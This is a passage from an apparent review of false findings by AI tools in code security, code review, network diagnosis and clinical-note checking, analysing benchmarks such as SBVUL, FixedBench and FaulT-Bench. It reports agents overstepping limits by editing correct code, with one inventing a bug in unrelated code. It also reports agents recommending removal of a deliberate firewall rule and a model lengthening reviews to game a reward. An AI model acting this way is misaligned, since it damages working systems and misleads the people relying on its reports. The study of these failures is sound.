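On the evenly split test set, 61% of A's flags and 87.5% of B's were real. A file that B flags is still about six times as likely to have a defect as an average file, so using B is much better than checking files at random. But its users will dismiss more than four false flags for each real one. For half of B's flags to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2.2% without B missing more defects.

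The conversion is accurate only if the detection and false-alarm rates are, and planted defects or unusually hard absence cases can distort both. At a 3% base rate, the false-alarm rate matters most. If B's true false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 10%, its precision rises from 18% to 30%, whereas raising its detection rate from 70% to 100% would increase precision only to 24%.

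## False findings in code review and security analysis

A security patch often leaves the dangerous line of code alone and adds a check in front of it. A reviewer who looks for dangerous lines will find the same line in both versions and has to notice that the check makes it safe in the patched one. Pinzger and colleagues counted how often this happens while preparing the test of SBVUL, their agent for finding vulnerabilities. In 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, they marked 380 statements that an attacker could exploit. For 113 of those functions, the patch changed none of the marked statements.

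### Patched functions that an agent still flags

SBVUL works in two phases. In the first, an agent receives a function's name, source code and location, and looks for statements an attacker could exploit. It can search the repository and read other files, for example to learn whether the function's callers pass it data from the network. It returns a list of candidates, each with a line number and a reason. In the second phase, a second agent, which can't see the first one's conversation, confirms each candidate, rules it out or marks it uncertain. It needs evidence for each verdict. For an unsafe memory copy, for example, it has to trace where the size comes from and explain how an attacker could influence it. SBVUL calls a function vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one statement. Both agents can only read code, not run it.

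The 200 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions come from 104 C and C++ projects. Opus 5.5 drafted the list of exploitable statements from the patch and public description of each vulnerability, and two of the researchers checked every function. SBVUL is not given either the patch or the description. A confirmed statement counts as correct if it is on the list and an AI judge accepts the explanation. In a patched function, every confirmed statement counts as false.

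The researchers ran SBVUL with two models whose weights are public, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and two from Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They ran Opus at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Patched functions flagged | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 42% | 26% | 23% | 23.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
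| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 57% | 61% | 29.5% |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 89% | 66% | 52% | 39% |
| Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 94% | 73% | 54% | 42% |

Qwen has by far the lowest false-alarm rate, but it isn't better at telling the versions apart. Its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by 18.5 percentage points, compared with 21.5 for Sonnet and 23 for DeepSeek. These three models differ mainly in their reporting thresholds. Opus tells the versions apart better, with a difference of 36.5 points at medium effort and 39.5 at extra-high effort. Each configuration ran only once, so the small gap between the two Opus settings may be chance.

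The second phase removed most of the false candidates. With Opus at medium effort, the first agent proposed 957 statements in the patched functions, and the second confirmed 266 of them. Of the 250 listed statements the first agent found in the vulnerable functions, the second confirmed 215 with an explanation the judge accepted. The first agent proposed slightly more candidates per patched function (4.8) than per vulnerable one (4.3), so its unfiltered list would have given a developer little reason to think the patched code was safer.

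Pinzger and colleagues estimate how SBVUL would perform in a project where 3% of functions are vulnerable. With Opus at extra-high effort, about 5% of the flagged functions would be vulnerable. SBVUL would identify the actual flaw in about 4% of the flagged functions, so a developer would have to inspect about 25 of them for each correct finding.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it applies the 54% rate from patched functions to every function without a known vulnerability. Patched functions are hard absence cases. Most functions in a real project have never had a vulnerability and may contain nothing that looks like one. If SBVUL flagged 10% of those functions, the 4% would rise to about 17.5%. The researchers plan to test SBVUL on unpaired benign functions, which would give a better figure.

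### Complaints about something other than the patch

Pinzger and colleagues take the false alarms to mean that models often fail to recognize that a patch has removed the vulnerability. They also applied a second scoring rule, from a 2025 study by Li and colleagues. Like the lenient rule that Lu and colleagues used, it counts a finding on patched code as a false alarm only if the finding describes the repaired vulnerability. The results under this rule suggest that failure to recognize the patch accounts for only a minority of the flagged functions.

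Under this rule, Opus at extra-high effort has an F1 of 0.868 and a Matthews correlation of 0.747. With 200 functions of each kind, these scores imply that 18 or 19 patched functions count as false alarms, compared with 108 under the strict rule. So in about 90 patched functions, Opus must have reported only some other problem. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's false alarms drop from 121 to 10.

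Some of those other complaints may be correct, but the researchers did not check them. The false-alarm rate for Opus would be about 9% if all of them were correct and 54% if none were.

### Whether missing context explains the false alarms

Li and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies found that language models could barely tell vulnerable code from patched code. Most of those studies showed the model a single function, and the researchers suspected that the models were making reasonable guesses about code they weren't shown, as GPT-4o did when it assumed that `erealloc` could return a null pointer.

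To test this, they collected the surrounding code for each pair: the functions it calls, the functions those call, and the relevant macros, type definitions and global variables. They also described the type of weakness to look for, marked the statements and parameters related to the vulnerability, and told the model to analyze only those. They tested 13 models on 400 of their 2,000 pairs, chosen to cover ten broad classes of weakness. GPT-4o judged whether each explanation matched the known vulnerability. In the stricter of two scoring modes, a model that reported a different problem in the patched code had to disregard it and look again, up to four times.

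Most models were 50% to 55% accurate without the surrounding code and with ordinary scoring. With the full procedure, DeepSeek-R1 was 67% accurate and judged 37% of pairs correctly. Precision was close to 0.8 for the two largest models. The models flagged both versions in only about 10% of pairs, but even the best missed more than half of the vulnerabilities.

Li and colleagues conclude that missing context had made the models look insensitive to patches. But the full procedure in their main comparison both adds context and stops counting unrelated complaints as false alarms. They also ran a condition with context and ordinary scoring, which could separate the two effects, but the figures they cite for their conclusion compare results with neither change to results with both. The markings also direct the model to the part of the function that matters, which is help that a reviewer of new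 code would not have.

SBVUL's results suggest that the scoring rule matters a great deal. Opus at extra-high effort flagged both versions in 51.5% of pairs under the strict rule, but in only about 8% under the rule that excuses unrelated complaints. The lower figure is close to the 10% that Li and colleagues report. The studies used different models and code, so the match may be partly coincidence, but their results conflict much less than the gap between 54% and 10% would suggest.

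SBVUL also let its agents look up missing context in the repository, but they still flagged many patched functions. DeepSeek looked things up about 25 times per function in the second phase and had the highest false-alarm rate. Opus made about five tool calls at medium effort and 14 at extra-high effort, and its false-alarm rate was nearly the same at both. There was no run without repository access, so it's unclear how much the access helped.

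Context doesn't prevent reasoning errors either. Li and colleagues read 37 cases in which either DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged patched code that the other model cleared. V3, unlike R1, is not trained to reason at length. V3 overlooked the patch in six of its 16 errors, and R1 in two of its 21. In the rest, the model saw the patch but judged it insufficient. In six cases, R1 reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to the wrong one.

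### False findings across whole projects

A developer who scans a whole project doesn't pick a function for the tool to check. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven tools in this setting. Five were specialized systems built around language models, two were general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code), and four were conventional analysers, which search code using fixed rules. They ran the tools on 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects, including several parts of the Linux kernel, and had each tool look for one class of vulnerability per project.

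Nobody knows which functions in these projects are clean, so the study measures the share of warnings that are false and not a false-alarm rate. The researchers had up to 300 warnings per tool and project judged against the code. These are pooled results for some of the tools:

| Tool | Warnings judged | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44 | 9 | 20% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 103 | 79% |
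| IRIS with GPT-5.4 (Java only) | 268 | 211 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 829 | 704 | 85% |
| SpotBugs (Java only) | 631 | 544 | 86% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 (C and C++ only) | 414 | 395 | 95% |

IRIS and RepoAudit are specialized language-model tools, and CodeQL and SpotBugs are conventional analysers.

Codex made most of these judgements, including those on its own warnings, so they may be biased in its own favour. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94%. For each tool and project, they aimed to check up to five warnings labelled real and five labelled false, which would have been enough to cover all 44 of Codex's own. This makes a large bias less likely, although reviewers may be inclined to accept a well-argued label.

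A tool can keep its share of false warnings low by reporting very little, and Codex reported fewer than two problems per project. But in a separate test, Codex found 165 (62%) of 265 known vulnerabilities. Claude Code found 192 (72%), and most of the other tools found far fewer. Codex therefore seems to greatly reduce false warnings with a modest loss in detection, though the two tests used different code.

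The researchers think Codex did more checking before it reported anything. It made 32 tool calls per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. This ratio is weak evidence, because a tool that reports fewer warnings will have more calls per warning even if it does no more checking. In total, Claude Code made 2,702 calls and Codex made 1,415.

### Why the warnings were wrong

Li, Jiang and colleagues also sorted 5,896 false warnings by cause. Two of the researchers read 355 warnings to draw up the categories, and Codex then sorted the rest. In a sample of 425 warnings, people agreed with Codex's classification 88% of the time.

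In 63% of the false warnings, the tool wrongly treated a harmless point in the program as relevant to a vulnerability. For example, one tool reported that a variable named `new` might be a null pointer, because it mistook the name for the C++ keyword that allocates memory. In 15%, the tool did not follow the code across functions or files. In another 9%, it missed a safeguard, such as a check on the input or a later release of memory.

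Claude Code made the second kind of mistake in the Linux kernel's memory management code, where it reported a memory leak in a function called `create_cache`. The function sets up a store of memory and, if a later step fails, can return early without releasing it. But the function that calls `create_cache` detects the failure and runs a clean-up routine that releases the store. Someone who reads only `create_cache` has good reason to suspect a leak, because the clean-up happens in the caller.

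The 15% probably understates the role of missing context. The researchers gave each warning one cause and first checked whether the tool had misjudged a point in the program. If it had, they did not count missing context as the cause, even if the tool had also failed to read the caller.

The pooled percentages also describe some tools much better than others. One version of IRIS, with the older GPT-4, produced 1,870 of the 5,896 false warnings, and 88% of those came from misjudged program points. Codex and Claude Code together produced only 112. Misjudged points caused 43 of Claude Code's 103 false warnings, code it had not followed across functions caused 20, missed safeguards caused 19, and paths the program could never take caused 15. Missing context was therefore a cause of Claude Code's false warnings but not the main one, which fits the evidence from patched functions.

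Other errors came from how a project is organized. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for the Haiku operating system and one for Windows, and no build contains both. A language model analysed two consecutive calls as if the first went to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, and reported a problem that could not occur.

### A code-review score that hides false alarms

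There is less evidence on ordinary code review comments than on security findings. Sphinx has 250 bug-free pull requests, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

This makes it hard to tell what the training achieved. GPT-4o scored 29.4 before training on Sphinx data and 41.1 afterwards. The clean pull requests are worth up to 10 points, so most of the 11.7-point gain could have come from fewer unnecessary comments. All of it could also have come from covering more of the checklists, with no change in false alarms or even an increase.

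Another of their experiments shows how little the score penalizes excess length. They trained a smaller model with a reward for covering checklist items, and reduced the reward when a review was much longer than the reference. When they removed this length penalty, the model wrote far longer reviews, which they describe as gaming the reward, but its score barely changed, from 25.7 to 25.4.

The labels also make "clean" a demanding standard, because Sphinx's checklists can include points of style, such as a missing description of a configuration field, alongside errors that break the program. A reviewer that suggests a clearer comment on a bug-free pull request loses the point for that item, just like one that reports a nonexistent crash. Reporting these two kinds of comment separately would be useful, since only the report of a nonexistent crash is necessarily a false finding.

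### What maintainers receive

For a time, some open-source maintainers received mostly worthless AI reports, as these results might suggest. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because of such reports. The bounty had paid outsiders for finding security flaws.

By the spring, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was writing that a growing number of very good reports, almost all produced with the help of AI, had replaced the worthless ones and become a problem of their own. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen covered his post, and maintainers of Vim, Node.js and the C library glibc supported his account.

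The end of the bounty may have removed one reason to send worthless reports. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, and points out that HackerOne, the platform curl uses to receive reports, had done almost nothing new that could explain the change. The same change occurred at many projects that don't use HackerOne. This testimony comes from people who read the reports, but without counts of valid and invalid reports, it can't be used to calculate a false-discovery share.

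The testimony is compatible with a 54% false-alarm rate on patched functions, because a maintainer sees only the findings that someone chose to send. Suppose a researcher runs SBVUL on 1,000 functions, of which 30 are vulnerable. At the rates for Opus at extra-high effort, it flags 28 vulnerable functions and 524 others. The researcher then tries to trigger each reported flaw by running the program. If this works for 60% of the flagged vulnerable functions and wrongly seems to work for 1% of the other flagged functions, the maintainer receives about 17 real reports and five false ones. More than three-quarters of the reports are real, although the tool's false-alarm rate hasn't changed.

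A test with patched twins measures the tool's judgement before a sender checks its findings, on code chosen because it closely resembles vulnerable code. The reports a maintainer receives also depend on the sender's checks and on which code was examined. Better reports could therefore come from a better model, or from senders who now test their findings before submitting them. Stenberg's account doesn't show which of these explains the improvement. Results from a twin test also can't be used to predict what will reach a maintainer after careful checking.

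The inbox also omits any real vulnerabilities that the filter removed by mistake. In the example, the researcher discards 11 of them along with the false findings. A maintainer who is pleased with the reports could not know this, but a test with known defects would reveal it.

Valid reports also take time to handle. Stenberg says their frequency puts the curl team under serious load, and different people may report the same flaw several days in a row. Each duplicate is a true finding, so it improves the precision of the reports but gives the maintainers no new information. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy load balancer, argues that repeated discovery also makes embargoes pointless. An embargo keeps a flaw secret while developers prepare a patch, but if widely available tools can find the flaw, someone else may publish it the next day.

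### Whether a false finding is pure loss

Even a careful reader needs time to reject a plausible warning. Li, Jiang and colleagues spent more than 150 person-hours on the 355 warnings they read by hand, or about 25 minutes each. That time includes classifying the causes, and the project's own developers would probably be faster. Still, at that rate Claude Code's users would spend about an hour and a half on false warnings for each real one, compared with about six and a half minutes for Codex's users.

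Claude Code cost less to run per warning than Codex, at an average of $1.77 against $2.93. But a smaller share of its warnings were real, so it cost more per real vulnerability, at about $8.30 against $3.70. These figures exclude the cost of having people review the warnings.

A false warning can also lead to a real bug. Suppose a kernel developer believes Claude Code's false report of a memory leak involving `create_cache` and adds a line that releases the memory before the early return. The caller's clean-up routine may then try to release it again, which can crash a program or give an attacker a way in.

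A false finding can still be useful, because it can reveal code that is safe for a reason nobody has written down. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in gpac, a multimedia project. In 4,827 of them, the code relied on a convention that certain functions never return a null pointer, so the callers don't check. Those warnings are false, but a new contributor might not know the convention, and a later change to one of those functions could make many of them true. A maintainer might reasonably document the convention or add a check where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

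This benefit depends on the finding being specific enough to teach the maintainer something. One warning about the convention in gpac could be worth reading, but the other 4,826 would repeat it. A flaw invented by misreading the code, like the supposed leak that depends on both the Haiku and Windows versions of Vim, is much less useful. False findings also mainly help maintainers who have time to act on them, and Stenberg's team already has more real flaws to fix than it can easily handle.

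Testers could measure whether false findings are useful by recording what maintainers do after rejecting them. If maintainers often add a comment, test or check that they would have wanted anyway, the findings had some value despite being false. Testers should still count them as false findings and report the useful changes separately, because a system given credit for those changes could raise its score by warning about every line that lacks a comment.

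## Agents asked to repair or diagnose something that works

A developer who receives a false finding can reject it, but an AI agent with permission to change the code can act on the finding and edit working software. Some teams let agents submit such edits without human review. In a computer network, a false finding can lead an engineer to repair a healthy device. The correct response to an absence case here is to leave the working system alone, ideally with a short explanation.

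An unneeded edit is harder to interpret than a false finding. The agent may have wrongly concluded that the code was broken, or it may have found that the code worked and changed it anyway because it was asked for a fix.

### Bug reports that are out of date

Several users often report the same bug, and once someone has fixed it, the remaining reports describe a problem that no longer exists. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an older study that put duplicates at up to 49% of bug reports. Their FixedBench test (May 2026) has 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. That collection contains real GitHub issues in Python projects, which software engineers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The researchers applied the developers' own fix to each project before the agent started. The agent received the original issue text, a working installation and the project's history, whose latest entry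 was the fix. It failed the task if it changed any executable code, but it could add tests, comments and documentation.

The five models changed code in 35% to 65% of tasks. The rate was 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, gives 32% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% for Qwen3.5-122B and 64% for Gemini 3 Pro, although the researchers write that even the best models changed code in at least a third of tasks. The software around the model also affects the rate. GPT-5.3 Codex changed code in 42% of tasks when it ran in Sorcar, an open-source agent framework, instead of OpenAI's own.

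ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which created the benchmark, published example runs from an earlier version of the test. In one, GPT-5.4 mini received an issue about the part of the Django web framework that opens a PostgreSQL shell. It immediately edited the code, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the edit. In another, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the reported issue. It then invented a bug in unrelated code and changed that code without checking whether the change did anything.

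FixedBench counts both runs as failures, but it would also count an edit that improved the code as a failure. According to a judge model, Sonnet fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one in 87% of the runs with unneeded edits. The researchers did not check how many of those problems were real. In 47%, Sonnet made a change that did not affect the program's behaviour, although the judge applied this label more readily than people did. The 35% therefore measures uninvited code changes, and the rate of false findings could be lower.

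### Instructions that allow for doing nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues gave two of the models the same fixed code with four different instructions. The table shows how often each model changed the code.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
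| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The third instruction still presupposes that there is something to fix. It made almost no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The fourth told the agent that if the issue was gone, it should report that and make no changes. This sharply reduced unneeded edits without making either model noticeably worse at fixing issues that were still open.

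The judge's labels give a rough idea of whether Sonnet edited the code because it had missed the fix. Given only the issue text, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 130 runs and edited it in 70. It acknowledged the existing fix in about 118 of the runs without edits and about 18 of the runs with edits, so about 52 of the 70 runs with unneeded edits showed no sign that Sonnet had recognized the fix. In the runs without edits, Sonnet also looked at the project's history more often (64%, compared with 31%) and tried to reproduce the bug before editing more often (49%, compared with 30%). Most of the unneeded edits therefore seem to have happened because Sonnet didn't check whether the bug was already fixed.

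The results for the third and fourth instructions show a different cause. Sonnet acknowledged the fix in 79.5% of runs with the third and 81.0% with the fourth, yet it edited the code in 34.5% and 19.5%. It must therefore have acknowledged that the bug was gone in at least 28 of the 69 runs with edits under the third instruction, and in at least one under the fourth. Telling the agent that it could stop made little difference to whether it recognized the fix, but made it much less likely to edit the code. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time, so these counts are approximate.

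More reasoning didn't have a comparable effect. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of unneeded edits fell from 38.5% at the lowest reasoning effort to 34.2% at the highest. But in the main experiment, the same model had a rate of 39.5% at the highest setting, so the fall is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same test.

### Wrong fixes that agents left in place

The fourth instruction also made agents more likely to leave broken code alone. For 150 issues, the researchers had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, write a patch that failed the project's tests. They applied that patch instead of the correct one and gave the agents the same issue, so the agents should have changed the code. The table compares how often they did so in the two situations.

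| | Correct fix in place | Wrong fix in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue text only | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, fix or leave alone | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue text only | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fix or leave alone | 11.5% | 6.4% |

If an edit counts as a report of a problem, both models reported problems at least as often on the repaired code as on the broken code. The fourth instruction made them less likely to report problems, with no sign that it helped them tell a correct fix from a wrong one. Developers who test it only on fully fixed issues would see most of the unneeded edits disappear, but might not notice that the models also miss more real problems.

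The two columns are not a fair test of discrimination, because the second contains only issues that GPT-5 nano failed to solve. These were hard for the other models too, and Sonnet solved 27% of them when it started from the original code and 9% when it started from the wrong patch. The drop suggests that the existing patch misled it, perhaps because a recent change that addresses the issue looks like evidence that someone has solved it. Checking the project's history, which went along with correct decisions on the fixed code, may be a disadvantage here, so a reliable agent would have to test whether the patch works.

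### Correct pull requests

FixedBench gives the agent a specific complaint. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (November 2026), Laura Wynter instead gave Claude agents a pull request and told them to review it against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced. Five of the pull requests had no planted defect.

Each model tried those five cases five times, and only Haiku 4.5 left the code alone in any run (9 of its 25). Sonnet 5.5 always edited it, and Fable 5.1 either edited it or deleted the new feature. The edits were fairly small, averaging about 8 lines for Haiku and Sonnet and 22 for Fable. The agents could not compile the code or run its tests, which made it harder to confirm that it worked.

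These results describe only five pull requests, and all five of Fable's deletions could have come from a single pull request. The study also counts any code edit on them as unneeded, even if the edit improved the code. Wynter ran nine free code-analysis tools on the pull requests, and none reported a problem in the changed lines. This is weak evidence that the code was clean, because the tools together found only 8 of the 31 defects planted in the other pull requests.

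When the agents were instead asked to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reported nothing on these pull requests, they made no edits. Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops the checker, and her team also wrote the scorer used to judge the repairs. The scorer has little room for bias on correct pull requests because it mainly checks whether the code changed. The choice of pull requests is a bigger concern, since the team wrote them and configured the checker with the projects' rules. The checker made no false reports on five of them, but that result may not hold on code from elsewhere.

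The agents had been asked to fix a list of findings, and the list was empty, so their restraint doesn't show that they could recognize correct code. Wynter notes that the comparison changes both the findings and the instruction, so it can't show which change stopped the edits.

Two other results suggest that the agents relied heavily on whatever list they received. When Haiku and Sonnet received comments from GitHub Copilot's code review instead, each edited the correct pull requests in 12 of 15 runs. In one defective pull request, four calls to a function were broken but the checker reported only one. Haiku repaired only that call in four of its five runs. Without the checker, it had repaired the defect every time.

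### False tickets about healthy networks

A network agent usually starts from a ticket, in which a user or technician describes a problem. FaulT-Bench, which Tseng and colleagues released in August 2026, has 72 scenarios in which the ticket is false and the network is healthy, nine for each of eight emulated networks. The emulated routers run real routing software, so the researchers could check the behaviour described in each ticket before testing the agents. For a ticket about an unstable gateway, for example, they confirmed that a computer at the site could reach the gateway without data loss and that the router's connection was steady.

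They tested three agents with the same 22 diagnostic tools. SADE, which several of the researchers had built earlier, used Sonnet 4.6 with written troubleshooting procedures and helper scripts. Claude Code used the same model without these additions, and ReAct, a simpler design, used GPT-5. Each agent attempted each scenario three times.

| Agent | Runs | No diagnosis before the limit | False diagnoses | Share of answered runs |
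|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 216 | 6 | 51 | 24% |
| ReAct | 216 | 7 | 33 | 16% |
| Claude Code | 216 | 18 | 21 | 11% |

Claude Code's lead over ReAct depends on leaving out the runs that used up their 20 turns. Claude Code correctly reported no fault in 177 of its 216 runs, ReAct in 176, and SADE in 159. The researchers suggest that SADE's extra procedures may give it more possible faults to report. The judge model rated SADE's reasoning on these tickets as the best supported of the three, so its higher false-alarm rate isn't a sign of careless work.

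The agents usually disproved the reported symptom. They then kept probing until they found something unusual but harmless, and reported that as the root cause. In ticket 7071, for example, the agent is asked to confirm that a port on router 4 is making the gateway for four computers at "Location C" drop out for a few seconds at random. The gateway is actually stable.

A hypothetical agent given this ticket sends a few hundred test messages from one of the computers to the gateway, and all of them get a reply. It checks the port on router 4 and finds no errors. So far it has good evidence against the reported dropouts. It then tries to reach a server in another office, and the connection fails because the company deliberately blocks that traffic. The agent reports the blocking rule as the cause of the dropouts and recommends removing it. The rule can't explain the complaint, because it blocks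 the same traffic all the time and doesn't affect messages between the computers and their gateway. An engineer who followed the advice would allow traffic that the company meant to block.

### Rewriting the tickets

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote all 72 false tickets in five ways, leaving the networks unchanged. In the first version, a confident, non-technical user names a definite cause and often demands a particular repair. The second makes this user unsure of the cause, and the third also removes details such as addresses and device names. In the fourth, an apologetic user suggests no cause, and the fifth rewrites the fourth in a demanding tone with the same details. The table shows the share of answered runs that ended in a false diagnosis.

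| Ticket | Checkable details per ticket | SADE | ReAct | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, technical | 3.2 | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| Confident, names a cause | 2.1 | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Same, but unsure of the cause | 2.1 | 28% | 32% | 51% |
| Unsure, details removed | 0 | 34% | 45% | 74% |
| Apologetic, no cause | 1.9 | 32% | 39% | 20% |
| Demanding, no cause | 1.9 | 27% | 37% | 19% |

Demanding tickets led to slightly fewer false diagnoses than apologetic ones, so a confident tone did not make the agents more likely to accept a false report. The agents did better when the ticket made a claim they could check. Removing the addresses and names raised the false-diagnosis rate across the three agents from 35% to 47%. An agent can test whether a named port is failing and reject the ticket if it isn't, but a complaint that "something" is wrong with the connection gives it nothing specific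 to rule out.

The larger rise, from 16% to 35%, came a step earlier, when the user became unsure and stopped asking for a specific repair, although the number of checkable details stayed the same. The researchers attribute the rise to the loss of a definite accusation, which an agent can test. That is plausible, but the rewrite also changed the user's certainty and the request. Much of the rise also came from one agent, Claude Code, whose rate went from 7% to 51%, while SADE's rose by only 8 points.

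Claude Code also made more tool calls on tickets without details, about 30 per answered run, compared with 13 when a real fault existed and the ticket described it accurately. It gave no diagnosis in 49% of runs on the tickets without details. Counting those runs, it correctly cleared the network about 13% of the time, compared with about 77% for the confident tickets. The longer search may explain part of the increase in false diagnoses, because it gives the agent more chances to find something odd.

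### A bias towards acting, or obedience

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unneeded edits in FixedBench to an "action bias", meaning that models act even when they should do nothing. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on coding tasks that nearly all need a change. Such training would explain why GLM-5 looked for something else to fix after it found the reported bug was gone.

The other explanation is that agents are obedient, so they accept a bug report's assumption that there is a bug and try to repair something. The SRI Lab found that models' results in its earlier test were related to their tendency to object to nonsensical requests on another benchmark, but not to their coding ability. Agents can also damage working code by following written instructions too closely. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working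 code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. When the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the existing code, Codex CLI rewrote none of it. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

A general tendency to edit does not explain some of the evidence well. With GPT-5 nano's wrong patches in place, both models left the code alone in more than 70% of runs, even without permission to do nothing. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs on issues that did need a fix and found that on average about 11% of the code in an agent's patch was unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers did.

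Simple obedience doesn't explain everything either. When a network had a real fault and the ticket blamed the wrong device, Tseng's agents ignored the ticket's claim and scored about as well as they did with accurate tickets. On healthy networks they also rejected the specific claim, but then reported something else. They seem to have rejected the ticket's explanation but kept its assumption that a fault existed somewhere. That could be obedience to the broader request or a habit of always returning a diagnosis. The answer form had a field for reporting no anomaly, so the agents could have reported that the network was healthy.

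A tester could separate the two explanations by varying what the request presupposes and whether the code is correct. The tester would give the same agent the correct median function from the code-review example and a version with a real bug, pairing each with three separate requests: "Fix the bug in this function", "Check whether this function has a bug, and change it only if it does", and "Someone has fixed this function, so close the ticket". An agent biased towards acting would edit the correct version under all three requests. An obedient agent would edit it mainly under the first, and under the third it would close the ticket even when the bug was still there.

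The tester should also have the agent record whether the function has a bug before it gets permission to edit. If the agent wrongly records a bug and then edits the function, the false finding is enough to explain the edit, without either bias. If it records that the function is correct and edits it anyway, the problem lies in how it decides what to do. Some runs should omit this step, because having to give a verdict first may prevent some edits.

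## Clinical notes, scientific papers and mathematical proofs

The answer key for clinical notes and scientific papers depends on readers' judgement, because nobody can run these documents like code to see whether they work. Readers also have to judge how much must be missing or unclear before a document counts as wrong.

### Correct and incorrect medical texts

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) describe *MEDEC* as the first public benchmark for detecting and correcting medical errors in clinical notes. It has 3,848 texts, of which 1,755 are correct. Each of the others contains one error in a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug, the next step in a patient's care or the organism that caused an infection.

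Most of the texts come from medical exam questions. One question describes a newborn with an injured collarbone and asks what to do next. The right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to its shirt, and the wrong answers include surgery. Annotators with medical backgrounds made a correct text by adding the right answer to the description, and an incorrect text by adding a wrong answer. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students planted errors in half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

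The researchers told the models that each text was either correct or contained one error. On the 925 test texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right verdict 70.2% of the time, the best result for any model. Two doctors who judged 569 of the texts were right 79.6% and 71.6% of the time.

The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but the models' rates can be calculated from their accuracy and the share of errors they detected. OpenAI's o1-preview detected 95% of the errors and flagged 62% of the correct texts. Claude detected 63% of the errors and flagged 22% of the correct texts. Both models date from 2024. o1-preview detected a larger share of every type of error than either doctor did, so it would have appeared to outperform them both if the test had included no correct texts.

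o1-preview also raised more false alarms on the hospital notes. The published figures imply that it flagged at least 70% of the correct hospital notes and at most 57% of the correct exam texts. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the exam material in training. Another possible reason is that a hospital note that no student altered may still contain a mistake its author made, whereas annotators wrote the exam texts around a known right answer. The difference isn't universal, since Claude was more accurate on the hospital notes than on the exam texts.

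### Facts missing from a note

MEDEC's errors are all wrong statements rather than omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges notice when a clinical note leaves something out. An AI scribe drafts the note from a recorded consultation, and a second model, the judge, compares it with the transcript. Fox works at Composo, which runs such a judge in production.

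The test required notes with nothing missing. The researchers audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The average was 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, used the list to repair the note, and kept the repaired note as the absence case. They then deleted one fact from a copy of the repaired note to make a defect item.

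Removing every trace of a fact was difficult because the notes stated about a third of their facts more than once. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by a panel of models. The final test has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% |
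| Also asks whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks about 62 facts one by one | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, flags missing critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Pipeline, also flags missing supporting facts | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking an ordinary judge about missing information raised both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Fox and colleagues saw the same effect with a similar instruction on 300 MEDEC texts, none of which had an omission. The judge flagged more texts but was no better at telling those with errors from correct ones. It flagged 97% of the texts with errors, up from 88%, and 73% of the correct ones, up from 53%.

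The methods that worked better first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. An omission leaves no text to point to, so the list gives the judge something specific to check. The pipeline uses separate calls to list the facts, grade their importance and check them. It flags a note if a critical fact is missing and names that fact. The single prompt, which an automatic optimizer wrote, gives the same instructions in one call. The model scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

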